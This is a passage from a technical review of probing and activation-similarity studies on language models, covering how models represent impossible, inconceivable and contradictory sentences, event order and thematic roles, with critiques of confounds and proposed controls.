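Lepori and colleagues did not fit a classifier. They took N minimal pairs, each with one sentence from category A and one from category B, and averaged the differences between their activations:

v = (1/N) Σ (hᵢᴬ − hᵢᴮ).

Here h is the residual stream in one layer at the final full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. The vector v is called a modal difference vector, where "modal" refers to possibility and necessity. The four categories form six pairs, each with its own vector and its own layer, chosen by cross-validation.

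To classify a new pair with activations a and b, they check whether a · v is larger than b · v. This is the same as asking whether

(a − b) · v > 0,

so anything the two sentences share cancels out, such as the fact that both are about drinks. The method has few ways to overfit, since it learns nothing except an average. But the task is also easier than labeling a single sentence. It needs no threshold, and it assumes that each pair contains one sentence of each category.

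In the examples above, the sentences of a pair differ in their last word, and the probe reads the token right after it. A vector for inconceivable sentences could therefore mostly represent that the last noun was abstract. The study compares its vectors with sentence probability, random directions, and the principal components of activations for ordinary Wikipedia text (the directions along which they vary most), but not with a classifier given only the words. The case against a lexical explanation therefore depends on how the vectors perform on other datasets.

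### Transfer to other kinds of violation

Lepori and colleagues tested the vectors, without retraining them, on three datasets. One includes biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with two wings. The other two include inconceivable sentences in which an inanimate object takes the role of a person, as in "The laptop bought the teacher."

In the five models with at least two billion parameters, the vectors equaled or beat sentence probability on every comparison these datasets allowed. Brown University's announcement of the research, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), reports roughly 85 percent accuracy in distinguishing categories as similar as improbable and impossible. Only the original dataset contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so the vector for that contrast could not be tested on other datasets.

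Two groups of sentence pairs were designed to prevent shortcuts. In the first, both sentences have the same words in a different order, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher," so counting words cannot distinguish them. In the second, the ending is more closely related to the subject in the inconceivable sentence. For example, a microscope funds scientific research in the inconceivable sentence, and a traveler funds it in the conceivable one.

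Only the difference vectors were reliable on both the reordered pairs and the microscope pairs. Sentence probability did well on the reordered pairs but made systematic errors on the microscope pairs, much as Michaelov's results would predict. Principal components did well only on the microscope pairs.

The two results are more convincing together than either is alone, because no single rule about the last noun gets both examples right. A probe that had learned only that sentences ending with a person are more likely to make sense would correctly prefer the traveler to the microscope, but it would also wrongly prefer "The laptop bought the teacher". However, the reordered pairs compare probable with inconceivable sentences, while the microscope pairs compare improbable with inconceivable ones. These comparisons use different vectors, which could in principle depend on different cues.

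Both groups also concern inconceivable sentences. For sentences that break a law of nature, the evidence that probes generalize is that they transfer from physics to biology. No comparable test on these sentences distinguishes possibility from relatedness.

### Size, training and the order of distinctions

The six models with fewer than two billion parameters did worse on the new datasets. Their probabilities separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than their difference vectors did. Since the vectors came from abstract nouns and the test sentences had inanimate agents, Lepori and colleagues conclude that these smaller models have no single direction that covers both kinds of error.

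The boundary of two billion parameters is only approximate, because the study included too few models near that size to locate it precisely. The smaller models are also mostly older, since four of the six are versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Age does not fully explain the difference between the groups, however, because the other two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and OLMo 2 1B, are recent.

On the original dataset, the distinctions emerged in much the same order with increasing model size, layer depth and training, the last measured on saved versions of OLMo 2 7B. The probes first separated inconceivable sentences from the rest, then probable from impossible, probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

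A single scale of likelihood would produce most of this order. If probable, improbable and impossible sentences lie along one line, the two ends should separate before either separates from the middle. The early split between impossible and inconceivable sentences doesn't fit this pattern, because they would be neighbors on that line. Abstract nouns may explain the split, since a small model can easily represent the difference between a concrete noun like "freezer" and an abstract one like "sigh".

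### Agreement with human judgments

People disagree about some sentences. To see whether activations reflect this, Lepori and colleagues projected each sentence onto three of the vectors: probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable. They then fitted a logistic regression that turns these three numbers, s, into predicted shares of human answers:

P(category k) = exp(aₖ + bₖ · s) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼ · s).

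The regression made its prediction for each sentence after training on all the others. The table shows examples in which people judged whether something that "someone is about to" do is possible. The regression's input was either the difference vectors or the sentence probability from Gemma 2 9B.

| Scenario | People answering "possible" | Predicted from difference vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
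|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

These examples are hand-picked illustrations, but the vectors also beat the baselines across three full datasets. They more accurately predicted both the shares of answers and which sentences people disagreed about. Sentence probability was at a disadvantage because it supplies only one number, while the vectors supply three. But principal components and random directions also supplied three, and they did worse than the vectors.

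Brown University quotes Lepori as saying that where people split evenly, the models also assigned a probability of about 50 percent. The probabilities actually came from a regression fitted to human answers, which converted the sentences' positions into percentages. The models supplied the positions, in which disputed sentences tend to lie between the clear cases. That is still informative, because the vectors were constructed without using human disagreement.

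The last three rows of the table are the closest this study comes to time, but they concern a biological limit on how long a person can stay awake, not the order of events. The sentences also differ in only one word, so a direction on which "years" scores lower than "hours" would rank them correctly. Adding "live in Paris for 5 years", which is possible, would test this.

### Contradictions and paradoxes

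A sentence can also be impossible because it contradicts itself, whatever the laws of nature are. Lee tested this kind of impossibility in August 2026 with Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained to follow instructions. The 85 test sentences cover 17 philosophical cases, each with an original statement, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same subject.

| Type | Sentences | Example | Coherent control |
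|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 24 | an object both entirely red and not red | an object that is red on one side only |
| Paradox | 32 | This sentence is false. | The previous sentence is false. |
| Underdetermined | 12 | a ship remains the same after every plank is replaced | a ship remains the same after every plank is repainted |

Gemma was prompted to label each of the 85 sentences as coherent, contradiction, paradox or underdetermined, and it chose the expected label for 47 of them (55.3 percent). Always answering "paradox" would have scored 37.6 percent, and Gemma gave that answer 58 times. It correctly labeled 31 of the 32 paradoxes, but it also labeled half of the contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls as paradoxes.

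Lee then merged the three problem types and trained a probe at each layer to separate them from the coherent controls. The probes read the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. Lee kept all five sentences about each case together in either the training set or the test set. Balanced accuracy was 0.50 at the embedding layer, where every prompt has the same last token. It reached 0.69 at layer 12 and peaked at 0.79 at layer 18. A classifier using only the number of tokens scored 0.54, and classifiers using words or short character strings scored at most 0.52. None of 1,999 runs with shuffled labels matched the peak, which gives p = 0.018 after correction for the 35 layers tested.

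The probe outperformed baselines based on length and vocabulary, but it may not have detected incoherence. Every coherent sentence was a control, and every original statement and rewording was a problem case, so the probe could succeed by recognizing anything that distinguishes the controls as a group. Many of the problem cases are famous, such as the barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves, and a model has probably seen them discussed as puzzles many times. The text baselines cannot test whether the probe is recognizing famous puzzles. Keeping each case together and shuffling the labels do not rule this out either, because the same difference recurs in every case.

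The rewordings raise a similar problem. Lee turned one sentence per case into a question where possible, while the published examples of controls are all statements. If every case has one such question and no control is a question, a rule that labels only questions incoherent would reach a balanced accuracy of (0.25 + 1)/2, or 0.625. This is higher than any of the text baselines, and a probe could combine the question cue with others.

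Lee acknowledges that coherence is confounded with a sentence's role, and recommends pairs that balance the roles. One could include coherent famous statements, such as "I think, therefore I am", and contradictions that nobody has written about, and reword the controls in the same way as the other sentences.

The study is also small, with 17 coherent sentences, so classifying one more of them correctly raises balanced accuracy by about three points. Not every sentence labeled "incoherent" describes something impossible. The ship puzzle is about what counts as the same ship, and everything it describes could happen.

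The probe's 0.79 is higher than the balanced accuracy of the model's own answers, which was 0.67 when Lee reduced them to coherent or not. Gemma may represent more than it reports, but a simpler explanation is that its threshold for calling a sentence coherent is too high. It accepted only 7 of the 17 coherent sentences. Lee's probe gave both classes equal weight in training, which corrects for that kind of bias even if the probe has no extra information. Another probe, trained to predict whether the model would answer "coherent", reached 0.92 at layer 17, so by that layer the activations may largely reflect the coming answer. That estimate is uncertain because the model answered "coherent" only 12 times.

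Lee also looked for individual features that respond to one type of sentence, using a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features at layer 12. The most selective one, feature 753, was active for three of the 32 paradoxes (9 percent) and for no other sentences. Those three could all be versions of the same case.

### Conflicts between sentences

In the sentence about Anna and Ben, each arrives before the other. A model has to relate the second statement to the first to detect this conflict. Two studies test whether activations reflect such relations, though neither uses statements about time.

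*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 pairs of stories, with one inconsistent story in each pair. In one pair, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the first story and never worries about her diet in the second. Both stories then contain the same sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger and fries. Eighteen pairs come from an earlier psychology experiment, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from the AI model Claude.

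The critical sentence is identical in both versions, so a probe that reads its last token cannot rely on the words in that sentence to tell them apart. Probes on six models separated the versions with 80 to 96 percent accuracy at that token, but with only 60 to 82 percent accuracy at the end of the story. The models may have lost the information by then, or it may have stayed at the earlier token, where it could still be available to later tokens through attention.

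The context differs between versions, so a probe might instead detect something about how writers set up an inconsistency, such as unusually emphatic descriptions of a character. Applying the probe to the activation just before the cheeseburger sentence would test this. The inconsistency hasn't appeared by then, so a probe that detects only the inconsistency should perform at chance. The study of grammar discussed below uses this control, and its probes detected almost nothing before the error.

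When asked to rate the coherence of the stories from 1 to 7, four of the six models rated the consistent versions less than one point higher on average than the inconsistent ones. Llama 3.1 70B showed the largest difference, 1.66 points.

In 15 pairs a character acts against an established trait, and in ten an event clashes with the setting, such as a rainstorm on a desert vacation. Probes were generally more accurate for setting conflicts, but people's reading times in the original experiment did not differ significantly between the two kinds (p = .523). de Langis and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on general knowledge of deserts than on what the story has established about Mary. Recognizing an impossible order of baking and eating would also draw on general knowledge, whereas recognizing a contradiction about Anna and Ben would draw on what the text has said about them.

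*Truth probes* are trained to separate true statements from false ones. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) examined how a preceding sentence affects their output. A prompt might contain "Four children are playing in some water", labelled as a correct description of a picture, followed by "The children are wet", also labelled correct. In other versions, the first description is labelled "incorrect", or is replaced with an unrelated description or random characters.

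The table shows the average probability of truth that one type of probe on Llama 2 7B, trained on statements without context, assigned to the second statement. One dataset describes pictures and the other contains school science questions.

| Preceding sentence | Science questions | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| supporting statement, called correct | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| supporting statement, called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.71 |
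| contradicting statement, called correct | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| contradicting statement, called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.28 |

The probes responded to context in the right direction when the prompt called the preceding statement correct. But in both datasets, they also rated the second statement as more likely to be true when the prompt called a supporting statement incorrect, which they should not have done. For pictures, calling the supporting statement incorrect instead of correct made almost no difference. The probes' outputs seem to have depended more on whether the two statements fit together than on which of them the prompt endorsed.

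Schouten and colleagues also measured the effect of irrelevant sentences. If p(h) is the probe's output for the second statement alone, p(h; q) its output after a relevant statement, and p(h; q′) its output after an irrelevant one, the error is

E = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |p(h; q) − p(h)|.

The error from irrelevant text should be close to 0. For the two probes in the table, unrelated sentences gave errors of 0.90 and 1.11, and random characters gave 1.04 and 0.99. An irrelevant sentence therefore moved the output about as far as a relevant one, although not consistently in one direction. Training the same type of probe on statements with supporting or contradicting context reduced these errors to between 0.52 and 0.72.

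A probe for contradictory orders would need the same controls. If its output changes after "Anna arrived before Ben arrived", it should change much less after "Anna ordered soup" and differently after "It is false that Anna arrived before Ben arrived."

### Impossibility, low probability or oddness

The three readings of an "impossibility" direction make different predictions, and a few sentences are enough to separate them.

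| Sentence | Impossible | Improbable as text | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| She ate the cake before she baked it. | yes | yes | yes |
| She baked the cake before she buried it. | no | yes | yes |
| She baked the cake before she eated it. | no | yes | yes |
| Ottoline braised the salsify before she plated it. | no | yes | no |

A probe for impossibility should respond only to the first sentence. A probe that tracks oddness should respond to the first three, and a probe that tracks low probability should respond to all four, including the last, which is unremarkable but made of rare words.

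There is fairly good evidence that the difference vectors do not just track low probability. They correctly classified the microscope pairs that sentence probability got wrong, and in the examples from Gemma 2 9B, sentence probability barely predicted whether people thought the event possible. A more direct test would train the probes on impossible sentences that are more probable than the possible ones. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* describes a similar test for grammatical errors, using probes built by the same subtraction of averages. The researchers took ungrammatical training sentences from the most probable fifth of their data and grammatical ones from the least probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned the wrong rule, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any of the 25 models.

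Nobody appears to have trained a probe on impossible sentences, but Michaelov's hardest sentence pairs could serve as training data. In these pairs, most models assign the higher probability to the impossible sentence.

Oddness is harder to rule out. Lepori and colleagues compared their vectors with human ratings of varied sentences. The probable–improbable vector correlated almost only with ratings of how likely the event was. The improbable–impossible vector also correlated with ratings of how easy the event was to imagine, whether the sentence made sense, and whether it was grammatical. If this vector represented only impossibility, there would be no reason to expect it to correlate with grammaticality.

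The impossible–inconceivable vector mainly tracked how easy a sentence is to picture. The researchers suggest that people may use imagination to tell the impossible from the inconceivable. A simpler explanation is that the vector's training sentences mention things that differ in how easy they are to picture, such as a freezer and a sigh.

However, a single scale of oddness does not fit the human judgments well. With only one scale, one vector would carry nearly all the useful information, but leaving out any of the three vectors made the predictions significantly worse on the dataset with all four categories.

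For comparison, grammar probes show that a model can represent one kind of defect separately from others. The researchers trained them on plausible sentences and tested them on sentences in which every verb has an unsuitable subject or object. A probe for general oddness should do badly on this test, since the grammatical sentences are odd too, but average accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. Grammar probes transferred slightly to contrasts in plausibility, truth and similar properties, succeeding in 11.2 percent of cases, compared with 55.9 percent when both training and test sentences contained grammatical errors.

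They also removed the overlap directly. If θ is the grammar direction and φ is the average direction for the other properties, then

θ′ = θ − (θ · φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

keeps only the part of θ that is perpendicular to φ. The grammar probes worked almost as well afterward. Subtracting an average of other grammar directions instead reduced them to chance, which confirms that the method can remove a signal when there is one to remove. These results are about separateness more than accuracy. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes labeled only about 67 percent of single sentences correctly.

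The same subtraction would work for the improbable–impossible vector. One could remove the directions for likelihood and grammar, then test whether the remainder still separates a sentence about a drink chilled with fire from one about a drink chilled with snow.

For stories, de Langis and colleagues tried to separate inconsistency from surprise by adding an explanation. In a third version, Joan had overheard people discussing a vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. This makes the cheeseburger consistent with the story, though perhaps still unexpected. The table gives the accuracy of the best probe for each pair of versions.

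| Model | Inconsistent vs consistent | Inconsistent vs explained | Consistent vs explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 58% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 64% | 54% |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 81% | 41% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 89% | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen3 8B | 80% | 48% | 53% |

The researchers interpret the low figures in the middle column as a sign that the models respond to what is unexpected and do not robustly represent coherence. But the last column is a problem for that interpretation, because the probes were close to chance at separating explained from consistent stories. If the probes detected surprise, and the explained cheeseburger were as surprising as the inconsistent one, they should have done this about as well as they separated inconsistent from consistent stories.

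Perhaps the explanation removes only some of the surprise. Suppose the activations for each version form a bell curve of the same width along one direction, and the explained stories lie exactly halfway between the consistent and inconsistent ones. A probe that distinguishes consistent from inconsistent stories with 84 percent accuracy should then be about 69 percent accurate at distinguishing explained stories from either kind. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 58 and 48 percent on these two comparisons. With so few stories, they may have failed to learn the subtler differences. A better test would be to train a probe only on consistent and inconsistent stories, then check how it classifies the explained ones.

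### What remains untested about time

These datasets contain temporal words, but none of the sentences described above fails because of the order in which two events happen. "Yesterday" appears as something to chill a drink with, and "5 years" as a length of time to stay awake. In one of Lee's contradictions, an object is red and not red "at the same time", a phrase that only rules out a change of color.

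As a simple first test, a researcher could take the existing improbable–impossible vector, built from sentences about freezers and fire, and apply it without retraining to pairs such as "she served the cake before she insured it" and "she served the cake before she baked it". The vector could not have learned any baking-specific phrase with "before". To check that it does not classify sentences as impossible merely because they end with baking, the test would also need pairs in which the possible sentence ends that way, such as "she mixed the batter before she baked it" and "she ate the cake before she mixed the batter".

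Success on those pairs would show that the transfer extends from physics and biology to violated prerequisites. Contradictory orders are a harder case because they do not fit the four categories. The sentence about Anna and Ben breaks no law of nature, and every verb has a suitable subject. Each half describes an ordinary event that is easy to picture, but the two halves could not both be true under any laws of nature.

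## Comparing sentence activations without training a probe

A probe learns from labeled sentences, so it can pick up cues in their wording. A simpler method, which involves no learning, is to take one activation per sentence, often at the final full stop, and measure how close the activations of two sentences are. If closeness reflects meaning, two sentences that describe the same events in different forms should be closer than two that share most of their wording but describe different events.

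The usual measure is cosine similarity. For activations u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, and u · v is 12 + 12 = 24, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

### The comparison for time

| | Sentence | Happened first | Compared with A |
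|---|---|---|---|
| A | She ate before she called. | eating | |
| B | She called after she ate. | eating | same event order, different form |
| C | She ate after she called. | calling | reversed event order, one word changed |
| D | She called before she ate. | calling | reversed event order, same words |

The main question is whether A is closer to B or to C. B and C contain exactly the same words, so an average of word vectors puts them equally close to A. But C matches A in four of five word positions, while B matches it in only two.

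An invented example shows how this can affect the result. Suppose an activation has four numbers. The first is always 10. The second is 2 for "before" and −2 for "after". The third is 3 if the sentence mentions the eating first and −3 if it mentions the calling first. The fourth is 1 if the eating happened first and −1 if the calling did. Then

- A = (10, 2, 3, 1)
- B = (10, −2, −3, 1)
- C = (10, −2, 3, −1)

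The cosine of A and B is 88/114, or 0.77, and the cosine of A and C is 104/114, or 0.91. C, the sentence with the reversed events, is therefore closer to A than B is, even though the fourth number gives the event order perfectly and a probe could easily find it.

If m is the size of the number for mention order (3 here) and e the size of the number for event order (1 here), then

A · B − A · C = 2(e² − m²).

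In this example, the comparison therefore shows whether event order affects the activation more than mention order does, but not whether the activation contains event order at all.

No published study appears to have made this three-way comparison, so it remains an illustration. Jina AI, a company that makes embedding models, has published part of it. These models turn each text into a single vector for uses such as search. The company made the equivalent of the A–D comparison by taking "She ate dinner before watching the movie" and swapping the two activities while keeping "before". The cosine between the two sentences was 0.983 in one of its own models and 0.968 in a model called BGE. Without a sentence like B, such as "She watched the movie after eating dinner", we can't tell whether 0.983 is high for a reversal, because the sentence with the same meaning might score 0.99 or 0.95. Further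 training on about 11,000 examples of negation and word order lowered the cosines to 0.926 and 0.933, but the similarity of sentences with the same meaning might have fallen too.

Comparing a sentence with a sound recording instead of another sentence ensures that a match can't come from shared wording. *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language* (2023) did this with 176 sentences, swapping "before" and "after" in each to make an incorrect version. The correct sentence was closer to the recording than the incorrect one about half the time, which is no better than chance. *Test of Time* (2023) found much the same for models that match captions to videos, using videos such as one where a red circle appears before a yellow one. Both papers tested older models built to match text with sound or video, so the results provide little evidence about current language models.

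Cosine similarity also can't show which of two sentences comes first, since cos(u, v) = cos(v, u). *Differentiable Modal Logic for Multi-Agent Diagnosis, Orchestration and Communication* (2026) tried to put five-sentence stories in order by choosing the order that made neighboring sentences most similar. This recovered 0.8 percent of the stories, the same as choosing one of the 120 possible orders at random. Some errors were inevitable because any order gets the same score as its reverse.

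### Who did what to whom

The closest completed tests reverse the roles in an event instead of the order of two events. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author" and compared each with four variants.

| Variant | Words | Form | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | same, plus "was" and "by" | passive | same |
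| The author saved the lawyer. | same | active | reversed |
| The attorney rescued the writer. | near-synonyms | active | same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | near-synonyms | passive | reversed |

The models tested were BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Persimmon 8B, all trained only to predict words. In all four, the original sentence was closer to the active sentence with reversed roles than to the passive sentence with the same meaning. This held for an estimated 95 to 100 percent of sentence sets in BERT and 77 to 91 percent in Llama 2. The 117 people who rated the sentences' similarity judged the passive sentence closer to the original. They rated the reversed sentence about as different from the original as the last variant in the table, which differs in everything.

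However, the passive adds two words to the original, while the reversed sentence only reorders its words, so wording may explain some of the models' preference. *Do Artificial Language Models Learn Syntax–Semantics Mappings?* (Guo, Snefjella and Blank, 2021), an earlier study of BERT and GPT-2 by three of the same researchers, makes a fairer comparison. It compares "Anna invited the composer" with "The composer was invited by Anna", which has the same meaning, and "Anna was invited by the composer", which reverses it. These two passives contain the same words, as B and C do. The original was no closer to the passive with the same meaning than to the reversed one. As in the invented example, the models might represent the roles but give at least as much weight to the order of the names.

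In their second experiment, Denning and colleagues used 50 sets of 24 sentences about giving, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Each set used twelve sentence structures, and each structure appeared twice, once with each person as the giver. The structures differed in up to three features: whether the sentence was active or passive, whether the receiver came after "to", and whether the sentence began with "It was". When two sentences differed in one feature, their activations were closer if the roles were the same than if they were reversed, in every model but BERT. When they differed in two or three features, roles made no significant difference in BERT, Llama 2 or Persimmon, and in GPT-2 the sentences with reversed roles were closer.

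In all four models, reversed pairs were also closer together than same-role pairs when no feature differed, but this comparison is unfair. If all pairs in a set are counted, 12 of the 22 reversed pairs have identical structures with the two people exchanged. None of the ten same-role pairs can have identical structures, because the two sentences would then be the same.

### Roles in classifiers and attention heads

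Denning and colleagues also looked for roles in smaller parts of the activations. They subtracted one sentence's activation from another's and trained a linear classifier to tell whether the roles matched. Accuracy was mostly below 60 percent. The best result, from layer 5 of GPT-2, averaged 59 to 67 percent but ranged from 32 to 99.5 percent depending on which structures they held out.

This classifier could miss roles that the activations represent clearly. Suppose one activation is 1 when the man gives the milk and −1 when the woman does. Subtracting one sentence's activation from the other's gives 0 if the roles match, and either 2 or −2 if they don't. No single cutoff separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier would perform poorly unless the sentences were ordered so that mismatched pairs always gave the same sign. Probes that label one sentence at a time avoid this problem.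 For example, Lee, Nair and Feldman's probes on RoBERTa separated reversed roles well, although their sentences also differed in plausibility.

Attention heads gave better results. Each head computes weights that determine how much one token draws on another. Denning and colleagues used the weights between the main words of a sentence to classify pairs, and the best of BERT's 144 heads reached 79 percent. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the giver than to the receiver in most structures. Denning and colleagues tested only BERT because in the other three models a token can't draw on later tokens.

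A model computes attention weights from the activations of individual tokens, so those activations must contain enough information to distinguish the giver from the receiver, at least in BERT. That information may be spread over several words instead of collected in the one token the researchers used to represent the sentence.

Training can also make cosine similarity more sensitive to roles. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), embedding models erred on 20.84 percent of role-swap cases and 29.17 percent of negation cases.

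### Comparing models with brain activity

In a brain-imaging study, 30 people read 108 sentences. The sentences came in six groups with shared vocabulary. Some sentences within a group differed in which noun had which role, for example with the director as the subject instead of the cameraman. The researchers computed the similarity of each pair of sentences from brain activity and again from a model, then correlated the two sets of similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis. Another 502 people rated the pairs for similarity in meaning.

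The table gives the correlations for the 918 pairs within groups, where shared vocabulary is least helpful. The brain data come from regions that specialize in language.

| Representation | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language and embedding models, averaged | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Word vectors grouped by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |

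To build the last representation, the researchers had GPT-4 label roles such as who acted and what was acted on, then compared the words in each role separately. This representation matched both brain activity and ratings better than the language models did. Across all 5,778 pairs, most of which share little vocabulary, the three representations differed little in how closely they matched the brain data.

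The language models were not sensitive enough to exchanged roles, but they did much better than word averages and correlated substantially with human ratings (0.639), so they capture a good deal of sentence structure. The brain correlations are small for every representation, so the order of the rows is more informative than the values. The sentences describe single events, so this study doesn't test the order of two events either.

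### Subtracting averages

If sentence structure dominates the similarity between activations, a researcher can try to remove its contribution. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) did this with DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*. They estimated what a sentence's structure contributes to its activation by averaging the activations of unrelated sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". They estimated what its meaning contributes by averaging the activations of its translations into six languages.

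They then subtracted the part of the sentence's activation that lies along one of these averages, just as they had separated the grammar direction from other properties. Afterward, they tested how well a linear classifier could identify the part-of-speech sequence, and how often a sentence's paraphrase was among the three closest candidates by cosine similarity. The table gives the best result from any layer.

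| Removed from the activation | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85% | 85% |
| structure average | 10% | 90% |
| meaning average | 85% | 66% |
| another sentence's structure average | 81% | 85% |
| another sentence's meaning average | 85% | 83% |

Removing the structure average nearly eliminated information about structure and made paraphrases slightly easier to find. Removing the meaning average did the reverse, though much less completely. The two kinds of information are therefore partly separable. The separation was weaker on Acevedo and colleagues' main measure, which compares sentences' nearest neighbors, and on that measure removing structure made paraphrases less similar.

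"Meaning" here could be mostly subject matter. A search for the paraphrase of a sentence about rules can succeed by finding another sentence about rules, even if the activations don't represent who follows the rules or when. Subtracting the structure average also wouldn't remove the order of mention from the four sentences about eating and calling, because they all have the same sequence of parts of speech (pronoun, verb, connective, pronoun, verb) and so share one average. But a researcher could average the activations for translations of A, do the same for C, and test whether B is closer to A's average than to C's. The translations would have to vary in which event they mention first, or the averages would still contain the order of mention.

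### A few numbers can dominate the cosine

Cosine is a sum with one term for each number in the activations. The contribution of number i is

uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

so a number that is very large in every sentence can outweigh thousands of others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five such numbers dominated cosine in the later layers of BERT, GPT-2 and two similar models. Removing one number from BERT's second-to-last layer changed which words were similar so much that the old cosines explained only 4.6 percent of the variation in the new ones. Yet the numbers that dominated cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

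Some newer models have the same problem. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that single numbers substantially inflate cosines in Gemma 3 4B and 12B, but finds much smaller outliers in Qwen and Llama models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with at most 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Averaging over all tokens can make the problem worse. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), it gave a cosine of about 1.000 for almost any pair of words, because one token near the start dominated the average.

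Even without such outliers, cosine similarity is a poor guide to what an activation contains. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, Nastase and Merlo (2025) compared the average of each sentence's token embeddings with the embedding of the special token that BERT-style models put at the start. In the Electra model, the two were almost at right angles but performed about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning, while in RoBERTa they were close together but performed very differently.

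A small difference in cosine can also affect the model's predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the activations of words such as "bank" in sentences about money and rivers. In Qwen2.5 32B, the activations for the two senses were more similar in late layers than in middle ones. But when the researchers copied a word's late activation from one sentence into the other, about 95 percent of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the activation came from.

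Researchers often correct for outliers by standardizing each number, which means subtracting its mean over many sentences and dividing by its standard deviation. Denning and colleagues did this, so a few huge values probably don't explain their results. In the invented example, standardizing over A, B, C and D removes the constant and turns every other number into 1 or −1. A then has a cosine of −1/3 with each of the other three sentences, so sharing A's mention order no longer makes a sentence more similar to A, and neither does sharing its event order. In a real model, A will still be closer to C after standardizing if hundreds of numbers depend on which verb comes first and only a few depend on which event happened first.

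## Reading results layer by layer

Researchers often train a separate probe at each layer and plot its accuracy against depth. The shape of the curve depends partly on which token the probe reads, what the researcher feeds into the probe, and how many layers they tried. These choices complicate the common reading of the curve as a timeline in which the model processes words first, then grammar, and finally meaning.

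### Which token the probe reads

In a left-to-right model, two sentences that begin with the same words have identical activations at every layer until the first word that differs. "She ate the cake before she baked it" and "She ate the cake before she baked the bread" are identical through "baked", so no probe reading that token can distinguish the impossible sentence from the possible one, and its accuracy curve on such pairs would be flat at 50 percent. The contradiction is certain only at "it", so a test of the whole sentence has to read that token or a later one.

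A later token carries the information only if attention has brought it there. In the stories about the vegetarian, for example, probes were more accurate at the end of the critical sentence than at the end of the story. The direction that carries a label can also change between tokens. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) looks for the directions along which contrasting versions of a statement differ most. For statements about cities, the first direction classified 99 percent correctly at the answer token but only 51 percent at the full stop, where the second direction reached 97 percent.

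Large changes can happen within a few tokens. At layer 31 of their Qwen3 model, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared prompts that led to short-term and long-term choices. The two groups overlapped heavily at the token that closes the user's turn but separated cleanly three tokens later, just before the model's answer.

### Full stops in three models

Several studies, including the one by Lepori and colleagues, read activations at the final full stop, but how much a model relies on that token varies. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules, such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set activations to zero in one layer at a time. Punctuation counted as necessary if the model could no longer answer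 correctly after the full stops and question mark were erased, and as sufficient if it still answered correctly when everything else was erased.

Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, in one of DeepSeek's 24, and in none of Gemma's. In a second test, the researchers replaced the activation at the first full stop with one from a different passage, then asked about a fact from that passage. DeepSeek's answers matched that passage about 60 percent of the time when the replacement was at layer 4, and about 20 percent of the time at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, and was nearly absent at every layer in Gemma.

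The models differ in size, and Chauhan and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights but trained only a small set of added weights in the other two, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Erasing activations is also a crude test. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the question mark alone was enough for good answers, yet erasing only the full stops led to bad ones.

These results concern what a model uses rather than what a probe can find. For example, Lepori's vectors worked at the full stop in a larger Gemma 2 model. But if a probe fails at the full stop in a model like Gemma, the information may be at another token. Comparing two models' curves at the full stop may therefore show where each model stores a sentence's content rather than how early it processes that content.

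### Odd endings in Phi-2

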